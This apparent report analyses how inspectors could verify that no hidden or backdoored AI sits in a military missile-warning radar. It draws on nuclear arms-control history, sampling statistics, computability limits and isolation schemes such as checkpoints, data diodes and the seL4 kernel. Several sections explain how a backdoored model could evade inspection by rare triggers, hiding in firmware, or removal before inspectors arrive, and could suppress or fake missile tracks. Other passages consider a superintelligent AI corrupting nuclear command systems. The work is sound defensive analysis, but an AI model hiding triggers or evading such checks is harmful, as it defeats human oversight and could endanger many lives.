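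The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike inside their canisters but differed in their neutron emissions, and the Soviet Union could not have removed that difference without giving up two of the SS-20's three warheads. By contrast, a backdoored AI model can have the same number of weights as a clean copy, take up the same storage and run at the same speed. An undeclared model is easier to find because it adds a file, although the file could pass for recorded radar data. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* observes that a civilian model and a military one can look the same, so even an inspector who recognised the file as a model might not know its purpose.

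Hidden programs are also harder to detect because they are easy to copy. Inspectors at Votkinsk could watch the gate through which every new missile left the factory. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of enriched uranium and plutonium, because it requires large plants or releases detectable emissions. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), the final assembly of a weapon can take place in a small laboratory and is hard to observe. By contrast, copying a finished model requires no new material, and a 4-gigabyte model takes about 32 seconds to copy over an ordinary one-gigabit network link. If a state deleted a model in front of inspectors, they could not know how many copies it had kept.

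Mittelsteadt warns that a state could add AI to a system immediately after passing an inspection. It could also remove a model before the inspectors arrived and put it back later. A deleted program may leave no trace unless someone was recording what the computer did. An explosion's seismic record, by contrast, stays in archives around the world, so Kitov was able to search the data for June 2020 again almost six years later.

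### Complexity, invisibility and secrecy

Mittelsteadt wrote mainly about drones, but the three obstacles he describes also apply to a warning radar. The most familiar is complexity. Military equipment runs long programs that outsiders struggle to follow, and machine learning adds parts that even talented engineers cannot decipher. Inspectors who do not understand a program cannot confirm that it obeys a rule. This would be a serious difficulty at the radar site even without AI, because all 200 of its electronic units contain firmware.

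He calls AI invisible because it has no outward sign and no standard set of ingredients. A uranium bomb requires enriched uranium, but no single component reveals that a machine uses AI. The output may not reveal it either, as officials found when the Chinese ship was nearly boarded. A track on a radar display looks the same whether it came from a written rule, a declared model or a hidden one.

Secrecy is a much greater obstacle for a treaty partner than for an owner inspecting its own radar. Military competition gives a state good reason not to reveal even which of its systems use AI, so a treaty partner may not know where to begin.

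These obstacles reinforce one another if inspectors treat the radar as a single object. Any part they have not examined could contain a program that controls the rest, so they would need to examine all the software. The host would refuse, and the inspectors could not read it all anyway. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors examine only the parts that matter to the agreement and assume that the rest contain AI.

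### What inspectors learn besides compliance

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, gives a general reason why states refuse inspections. Access close enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival where to attack. If states cannot find a level of access that reveals cheating without creating this danger, they may prefer no agreement. This is usually called the trade-off between transparency and security.

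*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why inspections put more secrets at risk for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need closer access when forbidden and permitted uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is also built into many other military systems. Both conditions apply to an AI model inside a warning radar.

To check the radar's declared model for a backdoor, a rival's inspectors would ask for its weights, so that they could run it on their own computers and try millions of possible triggers. But even an untampered model makes mistakes, and the same search could show the inspectors which echoes lead it to label a missile as debris. Their country could then design missiles to produce those echoes. The host could protect itself by showing the inspectors only the model's answers to a few hundred agreed tests, but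 those tests would be unlikely to include a rare trigger. The neutron measurement avoided this dilemma because the inspectors needed only a single reading.

Less detailed information can be sensitive too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that the location or capacity of a country's computers may reveal other strategic information. Mittelsteadt accepts that more openness means a greater risk of cyberattack, and leaves states to decide whether the agreement is worth that risk.

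An owner that checks its own radar faces a milder version of the same trade-off. Its engineers would compile a list of every unit, firmware version and weakness they found, which would be valuable to a spy. A more thorough search also involves more people, any of whom might be a spy. Still, the owner can restrict the list to vetted staff and does not have to show the results to the country most likely to attack the radar.

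The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no formal verification. Fujimoto and Benz attribute this to the number of governments and companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the fact that most biological research has both peaceful and military uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, partly because software is intangible and develops quickly. That seems right for a ban on military AI in general, but a rule about AI in warning radars would cover a limited number of sites, many of them too large to hide.

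### How much room a model needs

The size of a model follows from the number of its weights and the precision with which a computer stores each one:

storage in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often release models with 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts the storage to a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion weights fills 4 gigabytes (GB) and one with 70 billion fills 35 GB. Running either model takes somewhat more memory than this, because the computer also has to store intermediate results.

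Small devices can already hold models of both sizes. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer that fits in one hand, has 8 GB of memory and uses up to 25 watts. The larger Jetson AGX Orin has up to 64 GB and uses about 60 watts, roughly as much as an incandescent light bulb.

Military radars vary widely, but suppose that the invented site uses 500 kilowatts for its transmitter, cooling and computers, and that its tracking computers have a total of 512 GB of memory. The smaller model would take up less than 1% of that memory, and the larger one about 7%. If an attacker added the 60-watt device instead, the site's electricity use would rise by about 0.01%. Nobody would notice this on the site's main meter, because changes in the weather would alter the cooling load by far more. On a meter for a single cabinet that normally uses 600 watts, the same device would cause a 10% rise. The device's power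 use is therefore measurable, but only by someone with access to the right cabinet.

A hidden model also has to run fast enough to be useful. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the computer normally has to read all the weights from memory for each one. This gives a rough upper limit:

tokens per second = memory speed in GB per second ÷ model size in GB

With memory that delivers 100 GB per second, the 4 GB model can generate at most 25 tokens per second. With memory twice as fast, the 35 GB model can generate about six. Ordinary servers have memory in this range, so an attacker might not need to install a special AI chip. Six tokens per second would be slow for a conversation but could be enough to assess an occasional report.

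In 2026, openly available models of these sizes can summarise documents, follow instructions with several steps, write short programs and operate other software. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, already ran in 16 GB of memory. In OpenAI's own tests, it performed about as well as o3-mini, a reasoning model the company had released that January. A model like this in the fusion centre could plausibly recognise from written reports that a crisis had begun. Nobody has shown that it could then deceive trained officers for days without a mistake.

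Much smaller models would be enough for simpler sabotage. A radar classifier with one million weights would fill half a megabyte at 4 bits per weight, and the firmware chips on many circuit boards hold 16 megabytes or more. A backdoor in the declared model need not take up extra space.

### Where the contrast is weaker

Training a large model is much easier to detect than running one. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers of the most capable models need large data centres, which outsiders can find, and chips, which outsiders can count. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A state would find it very hard to train a leading model from scratch without attracting attention.

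Monitoring the training of AI models helps little at the radar site, because an attacker can download a model that somebody else trained openly and legally. Adapting it to a particular job takes far less computing power than the original training did. Monitoring the plants that produce enriched uranium and plutonium limits the number of bombs because every new bomb requires more of this material, whereas a trained model can be copied without training it again.

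Running a hidden model still requires a processor, memory, electricity and a connection to something worth altering. Inspectors who can open the cabinets may find an extra chip or an unexplained connection. Unlike missile inspectors, the owner's engineers can also run a copy of the tracking software thousands of times without risk, and use checksums to find any change to a stored file, provided that the original was clean.

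Some nuclear tests are also hard to detect. In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a secret test on 22 June 2020. He alleged that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. China called the accusation groundless. The head of the CTBTO first said that its monitoring network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later he added that it had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. CTBTO (2026) explains that the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were far too small for anyone to determine their cause from its data alone.

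The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a small signal with some features of an explosion but could neither confirm nor refute the claim. Kitov searched three days of data with a more sensitive method that looks for signals resembling those of past events in the same area. He found 30 probable events, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industrial work, but no analyst had yet reviewed them.

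*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a study by the US National Academies of Sciences that puts the greatest recorded reduction in seismic signal from decoupling at a factor of 70, in salt. In hard rock, like that at China's former test site, the factor would be between 20 and 40, so an explosion of 400 tonnes would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. Radioactive gas might still escape through cracks, but the network detected none after North Korea's 2009 test, which was not secret. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion.

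Both kinds of verification can miss small violations, but experts have a fair idea of what a state could gain from a small nuclear test. The National Academies concluded that explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and with developing simple low-yield weapons, while larger ones would allow more ambitious design work. Governments can use such estimates to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody has a similar scale for hidden AI, because a model's size is a poor guide to the harm it could do. A 35 GB model with no connection to the tracking software could not affect a warning, while a backdoor that added nothing to the declared model's size could make a missile disappear from the screen.

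## What it means to verify an absence, and how much certainty is enough

Without such a scale, it is hard to say when a search for hidden AI has gone far enough. It is also easy to overstate what a search has shown, because people use "verified" for several different results.

The meaning of "verification" varies by profession. In arms control, it means determining whether a state is keeping an agreement. Mittelsteadt points out that computer scientists use the word for checking whether software behaves as expected. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* also distinguishes monitoring, in which inspectors gather data, from verification, in which political leaders then judge compliance.

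### Four claims that people call verification

Engineers who said they had verified the software at the invented radar site might be making any of these claims:

- a proof about a specified property, such as "no input can make the tracking program delete a track without recording the deletion"
- statistical confidence from samples, such as "we ran the declared model on 299 recorded launches and it recognised all of them"
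- evidence that nothing has changed, such as "this software is identical to the copy we examined last year"
- a reasoned assurance case, such as "all the evidence together justifies relying on this radar"

Only a proof covers every possible input, including inputs nobody thought to test, but it covers only the property somebody wrote down. A program could satisfy the example above and still move a missile's track 500 kilometres to one side. A proof also describes an idealised program, so it can fail in practice if the chip or the translation into machine code does not match the description. For warning systems, the most useful proofs may be those showing that one program cannot reach another.

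Statistical confidence comes from testing part of something and drawing a conclusion about the rest. This approach works well when faults are fairly common and inspectors sample at random, but badly against an attacker who plants a single fault.

To show that nothing has changed, inspectors compare the system with an earlier record of it, such as a checksum of the software or, in Mittelsteadt's proposal, a profile of the machine's usual radio emissions. Neither comparison will reveal a backdoor that inspectors missed in the earlier inspection, so the result is no more reliable than that inspection was.

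An assurance case is a written argument that breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. For the radar site, the broad claim might be that no covert AI could suppress a warning. The smaller claims might be that none of the 200 electronic units contains an undeclared model, that the declared model has no backdoor, that nobody can log in from outside, and that other sensors would expose the error if one of these claims were wrong. This structure helps reviewers see which claims have little evidence.

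An assurance case is vulnerable to writers who start from the conclusion. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that they had missed the design flaws behind the fire, largely because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. Officials who have relied on a radar for decades might easily make the same assumption.

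Treaty verification also ends in a judgement of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides the process into five parts: the wording of the treaty, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. In evaluation, a government decides whether the other side has complied, which the report describes as an essentially political step. Technical analysis always leaves some uncertainty, and leaders have to decide whether it creates an unacceptable risk.

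### Why no program can check every other program

No inspection program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it would ever suppress a missile's track. This follows from Rice's theorem. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no procedure can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

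A perfect checker for suppressed tracks cannot exist, because it would solve a problem that Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. He showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Someone with a perfect checker could take any program P and write a new program that runs P in isolation, discards its results, and deletes a missile's track if and only if P stops. The checker's answer about the new program would then reveal whether P stops, and this would work for every P.

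The theorem leaves room to prove some things about software, although people sometimes think it rules out all such proofs. It concerns what programs do, so it does not prevent an inspector from checking what a memory chip contains. It also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. The radar site's tracking computers have 512 gigabytes, so in principle a procedure could work through every state they can be in. In practice there are far too many states to check, because their number has more than a trillion digits.

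Most importantly, the theorem concerns a single procedure that must handle every program. Engineers who need a proof about one program have several options. They can write the program in a restricted style, for example without loops that might run for ever. They can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and reject any program that gets this result. This method rejects some harmless programs, but the checker can be designed never to approve a harmful one. A person can also work out the proof and have a computer check each step.

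A proof can be very short if the program is simple enough. The earlier model with three weights reports a missile when its score is high enough. If w₁, the weight for speed, is positive, a higher speed always raises the score as long as the other two inputs stay the same. This proves, without testing any examples, that a missile cannot avoid detection by this model just by flying faster. It does not prove that the radar measured the speed correctly, or that the running model uses the same w₁ as the inspected copy. Proofs are far harder for large neural networks, and researchers have shown that for some models a well-made backdoor can be practically impossible to find.

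Even without a perfect checker, an inspector can sometimes prove that a program is harmful, because a single run on the right input can show that it suppresses a track. But when the possible inputs are unlimited, no finite number of runs can prove that it never does. *The politics of verification*, which the physicist Allan Krass wrote in 1985 for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, makes the same point about treaties. Evidence can prove that a state has broken an agreement, but no amount of evidence can prove that it has fully complied.

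### What a clean sample shows

Suppose each test has a probability p of exposing a fault, and an inspector runs n tests. The chance of finding the fault at least once is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent test has a 1% chance of revealing a hidden AI, an inspector needs 299 tests for a 95% chance of detecting it. If each test's chance is one in a million, the inspector needs about 3 million.

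The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that p is the same each time, and that the inspector recognises any fault that appears. Real tests may break all of these assumptions. If the 299 recordings of missile launches came from only three types of missile, an inspector could learn little from them about a fourth. The tests also have to resemble the situations in which the fault would matter. An enemy who controls a trigger can show it to the radar during an attack, even if it rarely appears in recordings.

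The 95% is the probability that the tests would have caught a model that fails 1% of the time. The probability that a model which passed is sound can be different, because it also depends on how likely a fault was before testing, which the tests cannot reveal.

The calculation changes when inspectors choose from a fixed number of objects. Suppose that exactly one of the radar site's 200 units has been altered, that inspectors pick units at random without picking any twice, and that they always recognise the altered one. The chance of finding it is then simply the share of units they inspect, so they need to examine 190 units for a 95% chance. If the attacker has altered more units, inspectors need to examine far fewer to find at least one of them:

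| Altered units among the 200 | Units to inspect for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 2 | 155 |
| 5 | 90 |
| 10 | 51 |
| 20 | 27 |

Sampling therefore works best against widespread cheating, such as a state putting undeclared models in many of its radars. An attacker who needs only one altered unit will alter only one, which is the case in the top row. If the attacker also learns which ten units the inspectors will skip, it can use one of those, and the chance of finding the altered unit falls from 95% to zero.

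Imperfect inspection lowers the chance of detection further. If an engineer who opens an altered unit notices the change only 90% of the time, examining all 200 units gives a 90% chance of finding it. No sample size can reach 95%, so the site would need a better inspection method or a second, different one.

Random testing is least useful against a backdoor with a precise trigger. A 64-bit trigger is a sequence of 64 ones and zeros, and about 18 billion billion such sequences exist. If only one of them works and the inspector tries a trillion different ones at random, the chance of finding it is about 5 in 100 million. At a million tests per second, the trillion tests would take less than twelve days, but trying half of all the sequences would take about 290,000 years.

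This calculation favours the attacker because it assumes that only the exact sequence works. A trigger that arrives as a radar echo would probably have to tolerate some noise. If a million sequences worked, the same trillion tests would have about a 5% chance of hitting one. The calculation also assumes that the inspector guesses at random, but an inspector with access to the model's weights may be able to search more efficiently.

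### When most alarms are false

Inspectors also have to deal with alarms about harmless parts. Suppose an owner tests 10,000 parts from its warning network, and 10 of them are bad. The detector correctly flags 99% of bad parts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On average it will flag 9.9 bad parts and 99.9 good ones:

share of alarms that are right = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

Roughly ten out of eleven alarms would be false, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. If the detector's mistakes are independent, there would also be about a one in ten chance that it had passed at least one of the ten bad parts.

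A second test would help a great deal. If the owner put only the flagged parts through a different test with the same error rates, about 91% of the parts that failed both would be bad. This holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated, and a harmless but unusual chip from a new supplier might fail both.

These error rates matter for Mittelsteadt's proposal to monitor radio emissions. He cites research that detected malicious software from a device's emissions more than 99% of the time, and concludes that similar equipment could detect forbidden AI activity "with certainty beyond a reasonable doubt". But the 99% is only a detection rate. Without a false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common violations are, nobody can work out how likely an alarm is to be correct, and if there are no violations, every alarm is false. Nobody has such an estimate for warning systems, since no hidden AI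 has been publicly confirmed in one.

### Nitze's standard

When the United States negotiated nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union, it had to decide how much doubt about compliance it could tolerate. In the 1970s officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect a militarily significant violation soon enough to offset the danger. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also detect smaller violations that called for a political response. The Congressional Research Service judges that the two standards were much alike in practice.

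Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, gave the best-known version of the standard for how much certainty is enough. If the other side broke a treaty in any militarily significant way, he wanted the United States to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit of the violation. When he defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence". A senator restated the standard during the debate on banning chemical weapons and warned that new fields of arms control would offer fewer absolute certainties (Congressional Record, 1996).

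SIPRI describes three schools of thought in American politics about Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. The "substantive" school cared about violations that could shift the military balance. The "legalistic" school cared about every violation, because a state that cheated on small things might cheat on large ones. The "metaphysical" school wanted the Soviet Union to prove that it was not cheating. Its motto came from the analyst Amrom Katz: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." SIPRI points out that this is true by definition and would be equally true if the Soviets had hidden nothing.

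The substantive school relied on an argument that Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, called a double bind. Cheating would be either too small to matter or too large to hide. This was plausible for missiles, since a few extra would hardly have changed the balance between two enormous arsenals. Even then, it was politically awkward. One proposal would have tolerated undetected production of plutonium or enriched uranium equal to 1% of the American stockpile each year, enough for at least 1,000 bombs. Brown said the political problem was the real one for a president, because an accusation of accepting so many illegal bombs would probably make the front page of the New York Times.

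The double bind mostly fails for hidden AI, because a change too small to detect could still matter a great deal. By contrast, General John Shalikashvili, then the most senior American officer, pointed out that an illegal stock of chemical agent is of little military use without delivery weapons, handling facilities and trained troops, any of which inspectors might detect. A backdoor in a radar requires none of these, because the radar's owner already maintains and operates everything the backdoor needs.

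Nitze's standard can still be useful if inspectors apply it to the whole warning network. An unlisted model that sorts maintenance records would break a promise to declare all AI, but it would be militarily trivial as long as it could not reach the tracking software. A backdoor in one radar's classifier could be very serious if only that radar covered a stretch of sky, and less so if an independent satellite also covered it. The owner can therefore make an undetected violation less significant by isolating the tracking software and adding independent sensors.

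Detecting a violation "in time" is harder for a warning radar than it was for missiles. A state that secretly built missiles would have needed months or years to deploy enough of them to matter, and its rival could have used that time to respond. A program hidden in a radar might do nothing until an attack began and then do its damage within minutes. Finding it then would be too late, so either inspectors have to find it beforehand or the radar's owner needs another way to learn of the attack.

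Detection also has to lead to a response. The Congressional Research Service notes that many critics of the Cold War treaties expected the United States to do nothing about any Soviet violations it detected. An owner who finds a planted device can disconnect the equipment and replace it. A treaty partner can complain, demand an explanation or leave the agreement, but it cannot remove an AI model from another country's radar.

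The chance of detection needed depends partly on whom the inspections are meant to deter. SIPRI contrasts a government that demands a 90% chance of detecting a secret nuclear test with one that thinks 30% would deter a cheat. A low chance of detection matters less when inspections are repeated. A device that stayed in place through five inspections, each with an independent 30% chance of finding it, would face an 83% chance of discovery. But if all five used the same method, a device that escaped the first would probably escape the rest. Deterrence works better on a treaty partner, who would be blamed for anything found, than on an unknown attacker who planted a chip through a supplier.

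### Could hidden AI prevent retaliation?

How much doubt a nuclear state can accept depends heavily on what the worst hidden program could do. Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If hidden AI could remove that ability, even a small chance of failing to detect the AI might be intolerable.

Most writers on this question have in mind AI well beyond present systems, often artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass people in every strategically important field. A model planted in advance could serve the same purpose as the outside attacks these writers tend to imagine.

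Such an AI might prevent a state from detecting an attack. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that inserts fake images into a satellite feed, corrupts the inputs of automatic detection systems and imitates people in the nuclear chain of command. Such an AI might also cut a state's communication with its weapons. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider whether advanced AI could hack the systems that transmit launch orders, but they leave the question open and warn against imagining AI that can do anything.

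The most direct defense is an air gap, which means the system has no connection to outside networks. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that states can isolate nuclear command systems thoroughly enough to prevent a disabling cyberattack. Isolation protects well against an AI agent working from abroad, but less well against a program that arrives inside a replacement part or an update. Stuxnet, for example, reached Iranian computers that had no internet connection. Goldstein and Salib add that nuclear weapons cannot be hacked directly because they are not networked, but this does not protect the links that carry their orders.

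Redundancy makes the links that carry launch orders harder to cut. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay posted on an AI forum, argues that even mass assassinations and the loss of the internet would not stop a launch order, because it could still travel through hardened satellites or an airborne command post. According to the essay, an attack on command systems would delay a decision by minutes or hours at most. The attacker would have to use that time to find and destroy the remaining weapons. Redundancy gives less protection if several links contain the same compromised part.

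Submarines make it very hard to destroy the remaining weapons so quickly. They stay hidden under a vast ocean, and Goldstein and Salib note that physics limits how far a useful signal such as engine noise can travel through seawater. The Modern War Institute takes seriously the possibility that AI could find submarines from tiny changes in water temperature or from their wakes. But it also expects AI to help submarines hide, for example by steering underwater drones that imitate them. An attacker unsure of a submarine's position would have to use many warheads on empty ocean. Delaney thinks an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch, enough to destroy many cities.

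The crew of a submarine that survives an attack still needs instructions. An American crew waits for an authenticated order before firing, so a hidden program that blocked every message would keep it from firing for as long as the blockage lasted. Britain has prepared for this by having each prime minister write sealed letters of instruction, which a submarine's commander opens if the government appears to have been destroyed.

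None of these arguments has been tested, and Goldstein and Salib describe their own as a starting point for better analysis. On balance, the replies make it very unlikely that hidden AI alone could disarm a large nuclear state. They are less convincing about a short interruption during a crisis, when a state could lose the land-based missiles it might have launched on warning. They also barely cover false warnings. Air gaps and submarines do not stop a planted program from showing an attack that is not happening, although a leader who trusts the submarines to survive has less reason to fire before checking.

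### Suspicion without proof

A state may act on its fears even if the replies are correct. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government afraid of losing its deterrent might allow more people to order a launch, or build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless somebody keeps stopping it. Either step would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for passing launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cut off the leadership, according to the Modern War Institute. In 2022 North Korea declared that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangered its command system. It did not say how certain it would have to be that an attack had caused the danger. A government that mistook a software fault for sabotage might think the condition had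 been met.

A rival might create this kind of fear without planting anything. Delaney observes that China could insert backdoors into American AI models or merely claim to have done so, and that either might stop the United States from trusting its models for sensitive work. Making the claim takes almost no effort, but a model's owner could search for months and still be unable to disprove it.

Uncertainty can also discourage an attack. According to the Modern War Institute, doubt about the nuclear balance may reduce the temptation to strike first, but anything that weakens a state's confidence in its ability to launch could be destabilising. The effect therefore depends largely on who is uncertain. An attacker who has planted a program in a rival's warning system can hardly test it there, and may hesitate to rely on code in a nuclear war that has never been used in a real attack. But an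 owner who doubts the same system is under pressure to act before it fails.

More inspection does not necessarily remove suspicion. SIPRI describes an experiment in which student supervisors oversaw two workers but could closely watch only one. Both workers produced the same amount. When asked afterwards which worker needed closer watching, almost all the supervisors chose the one they had already been watching, apparently because that worker might have behaved well only while being observed. A state that submits to constant inspection could be distrusted for the same reason.

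At the radar site, what inspectors should conclude depends heavily on what they believed beforehand. Suppose they examine 190 of the 200 units perfectly and find nothing, and that a dishonest host would have altered exactly one unit. Inspectors who had put the chance of cheating at 10% should lower it to about 0.6%, those who started at 50% should lower it to about 5%, and those who started at 99% should lower it only to about 83%. Anyone who thinks the host removed the device before the inspection has no reason to change their mind.

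In the late 1950s, according to SIPRI, some American politicians treated the lack of evidence for large Soviet missile deployments as a sign that the deployments were about to begin. Trust can be as resistant to evidence as suspicion. In 1941 Stalin was so sure that Hitler would keep their non-aggression pact that he ignored clear signs of the coming German invasion.

False alarms could make the problem worse for a state that is keeping its word. If inspectors used a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate on all 200 units at a clean site, they would have an 87% chance of getting at least one alarm. A suspicious partner might take that alarm as proof. An agreement would therefore need a way to follow up alarms before anyone makes an accusation, such as a second test of a different kind and a private forum for discussing the result. The New START treaty of 2010 between the United States and Russia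 provided such a forum, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which met twice in the treaty's first eleven months.

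## Limiting what any AI in the system can reach

Searching all 200 units at the radar site would probably produce a false alarm, but inspectors who skipped some could miss the only one that matters. They could avoid much of this searching by showing that no AI hidden anywhere at the site could control a critical function, such as firing a weapon or sending an order. Mittelsteadt worked out such a scheme in 2021, mainly for armed drones.

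### Verification zones, quarantine zones and checkpoints

Military machines consist of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapons release, which usually have their own software. In Mittelsteadt's scheme, states first agree which functions humans must control and which subsystems carry them out. Those subsystems become verification zones, which the host opens to inspectors so they can trace where instructions come from. The host may keep everything else closed as quarantine zones. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI, so the host does not have to prove what is inside.

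The inspectors look for AI in the verification zone and trace each incoming instruction to its source. If an instruction can come from a quarantine zone, they have to treat the function as open to AI control. If instructions can come only from a person or from another verification zone without AI, the function passes.

Most zones need to exchange some data, so Mittelsteadt adds checkpoints. A checkpoint is a program that every instruction must go through to enter a verification zone. It accepts only certain instructions from certain sources, and its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand. The strictest kind accepts instructions only from a human operator. A mixed kind, which he calls a "centaur checkpoint", might let a navigation AI send target coordinates to a weapon but block a command to fire.

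In his example, an inspector wants to confirm that a drone cannot use force without a human decision. The weapons-release subsystem is a verification zone, while the fuel system, which is irrelevant, stays closed to inspection. The inspector checks the weapons subsystem for AI and then traces its inputs. The drone passes if the command to fire can come only from a human, through equipment the inspector has examined. It fails if a closed computer can send the command, even if that computer contains no AI.

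This result is less reassuring with a mixed checkpoint, because an AI that supplies the coordinates largely determines what the weapon hits, even if a person gives the order to fire. The scheme can trace a command to a human but cannot show whether that human had good information, which the officials in the Chinese ship case lacked.

### Dividing up the radar site

Suppose two rivals agreed that no AI at the invented radar site may send an attack alert to national command or change the software of other equipment. The host would want to keep inspectors away from the antenna, receivers, signal processor and tracking computers, because they reveal how the radar recognises missiles. It might let inspectors examine the 15 units of the link and, say, five fusion-centre units that send alerts. Inspectors would then examine those 20 units and assume the other 180 contain AI.

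A checkpoint on the link could accept only messages that give the time and an object's position and speed. It could reject a message that came from an unlisted computer or reported a missile outside the area the radar covers. A second checkpoint could allow an alert only when an officer turns a switch that has its own wire to the alert equipment.

An automatic alert like the American one would fail this inspection because the data that trigger it come from computers the inspectors can't examine. The host would have to put an officer between those computers and the alert, or open the computers to inspection. Even with an officer, the inspectors would have verified only who could send the alert.

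### Data that a warning centre cannot refuse

A drone's weapon can safely reject every command from an untrusted source, because a weapon that does nothing harms nobody. A warning centre can't detect missiles without data from its sensors, so the checkpoint on the link has to accept tracks from the closed tracking computers, and it can check only their form. If a hidden model fabricated a missile track with a plausible position and speed, the checkpoint would pass it. If the model deleted a real missile's track, the checkpoint would not detect the deletion, because it would have no track to check.

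A more rigorous checkpoint would not solve this. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a filter proven to accept exactly the requests that its written policy allows. If the proof's nine stated assumptions hold, no forbidden message can get through, however it is formatted. But the filter cannot check whether a reported missile exists, because it has no independent data on what is in the sky. Detecting a well-formed false track requires another source of information, such as an independent sensor.

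The filter's rules are stored separately from its program, so an owner can change them without repeating the proof. This is a drawback for a treaty partner, because the host could loosen the rules after the inspectors leave.

Confinement can still protect orders. If every order must pass through equipment that checks its authentication code before it reaches the transmitter, a hidden model elsewhere cannot send a false order without the right codes. But it could block a genuine order if it controlled equipment on every path the order could take.

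Similarly, if the tracking computers accept software updates from only one approved source, a model in the signal processor cannot install a copy of itself on them. This restriction would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, which came through an approved source.

On links between sites, a checkpoint that accepts only tracks prevents an AI agent in the radar from logging in to the fusion centre. The checkpoint can also limit the data rate. At 5 kilobytes per second, copying a 4-gigabyte model would take more than nine days instead of half a minute. A program on the receiving side would also have to reassemble the model from what looked like radar tracks.

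Besides misleading the officers, a malformed message can let an attacker take over the computer that receives it, because parsers, the software that turns incoming data into a form other programs can use, often contain exploitable mistakes. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, links roughly 80% of the software weaknesses in a standard public catalogue to parsing. With a proven parser at the checkpoint, a hidden model in the radar could still send false tracks but could not use malformed ones to take over the fusion centre.

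### Air gaps and one-way links

An air gap can also separate parts of a single machine. If no wire or radio connects a drone's weapon to a closed computer, an AI in that computer cannot fire the weapon. DARPA says that air gaps and obscurity traditionally protected computers built into military equipment. A warning radar cannot rely on a complete air gap because it has to send its tracks to someone.

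A one-way link lets tracks out without letting anything in. The hardware version, often called a data diode, can be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so it cannot send anything back, and an inspector can confirm this by examining a few parts.

If the radar sent its tracks to the fusion centre through a data diode, an attacker in the fusion centre could not use that link to enter the radar. The diode would not protect the fusion centre from false tracks, because they travel in the permitted direction. The radar also could not confirm that a track had arrived, so it might have to send each one several times. Commands that tell the radar where to look would need a separate channel with its own checkpoint.

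A link is harder to make one-way when both programs run on the same computer. The receiving program might send a hidden signal back by varying how quickly it reads messages, if the sending program can measure the delay. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes ways to close this backward channel in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, but they have not yet been proved to work.

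### A small kernel with a mathematical proof

When two zones share a computer, their separation depends on the operating system, whose kernel controls the memory and decides which programs can communicate. This dependence is a weak point in Mittelsteadt's scheme, because he expects states to keep their operating systems secret and would let inspectors work without seeing inside them. A tampered kernel could rewrite a checkpoint's memory or let messages bypass the checkpoint. Inspectors can leave an operating system unexamined only if it runs on different hardware from the verification zone.

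Most kernels are too large to examine thoroughly. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and gives a rule of thumb of one to three mistakes per thousand lines. At that rate, ten million lines would contain 10,000 to 30,000 mistakes. The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines because it leaves files, networking and device drivers to separate programs.

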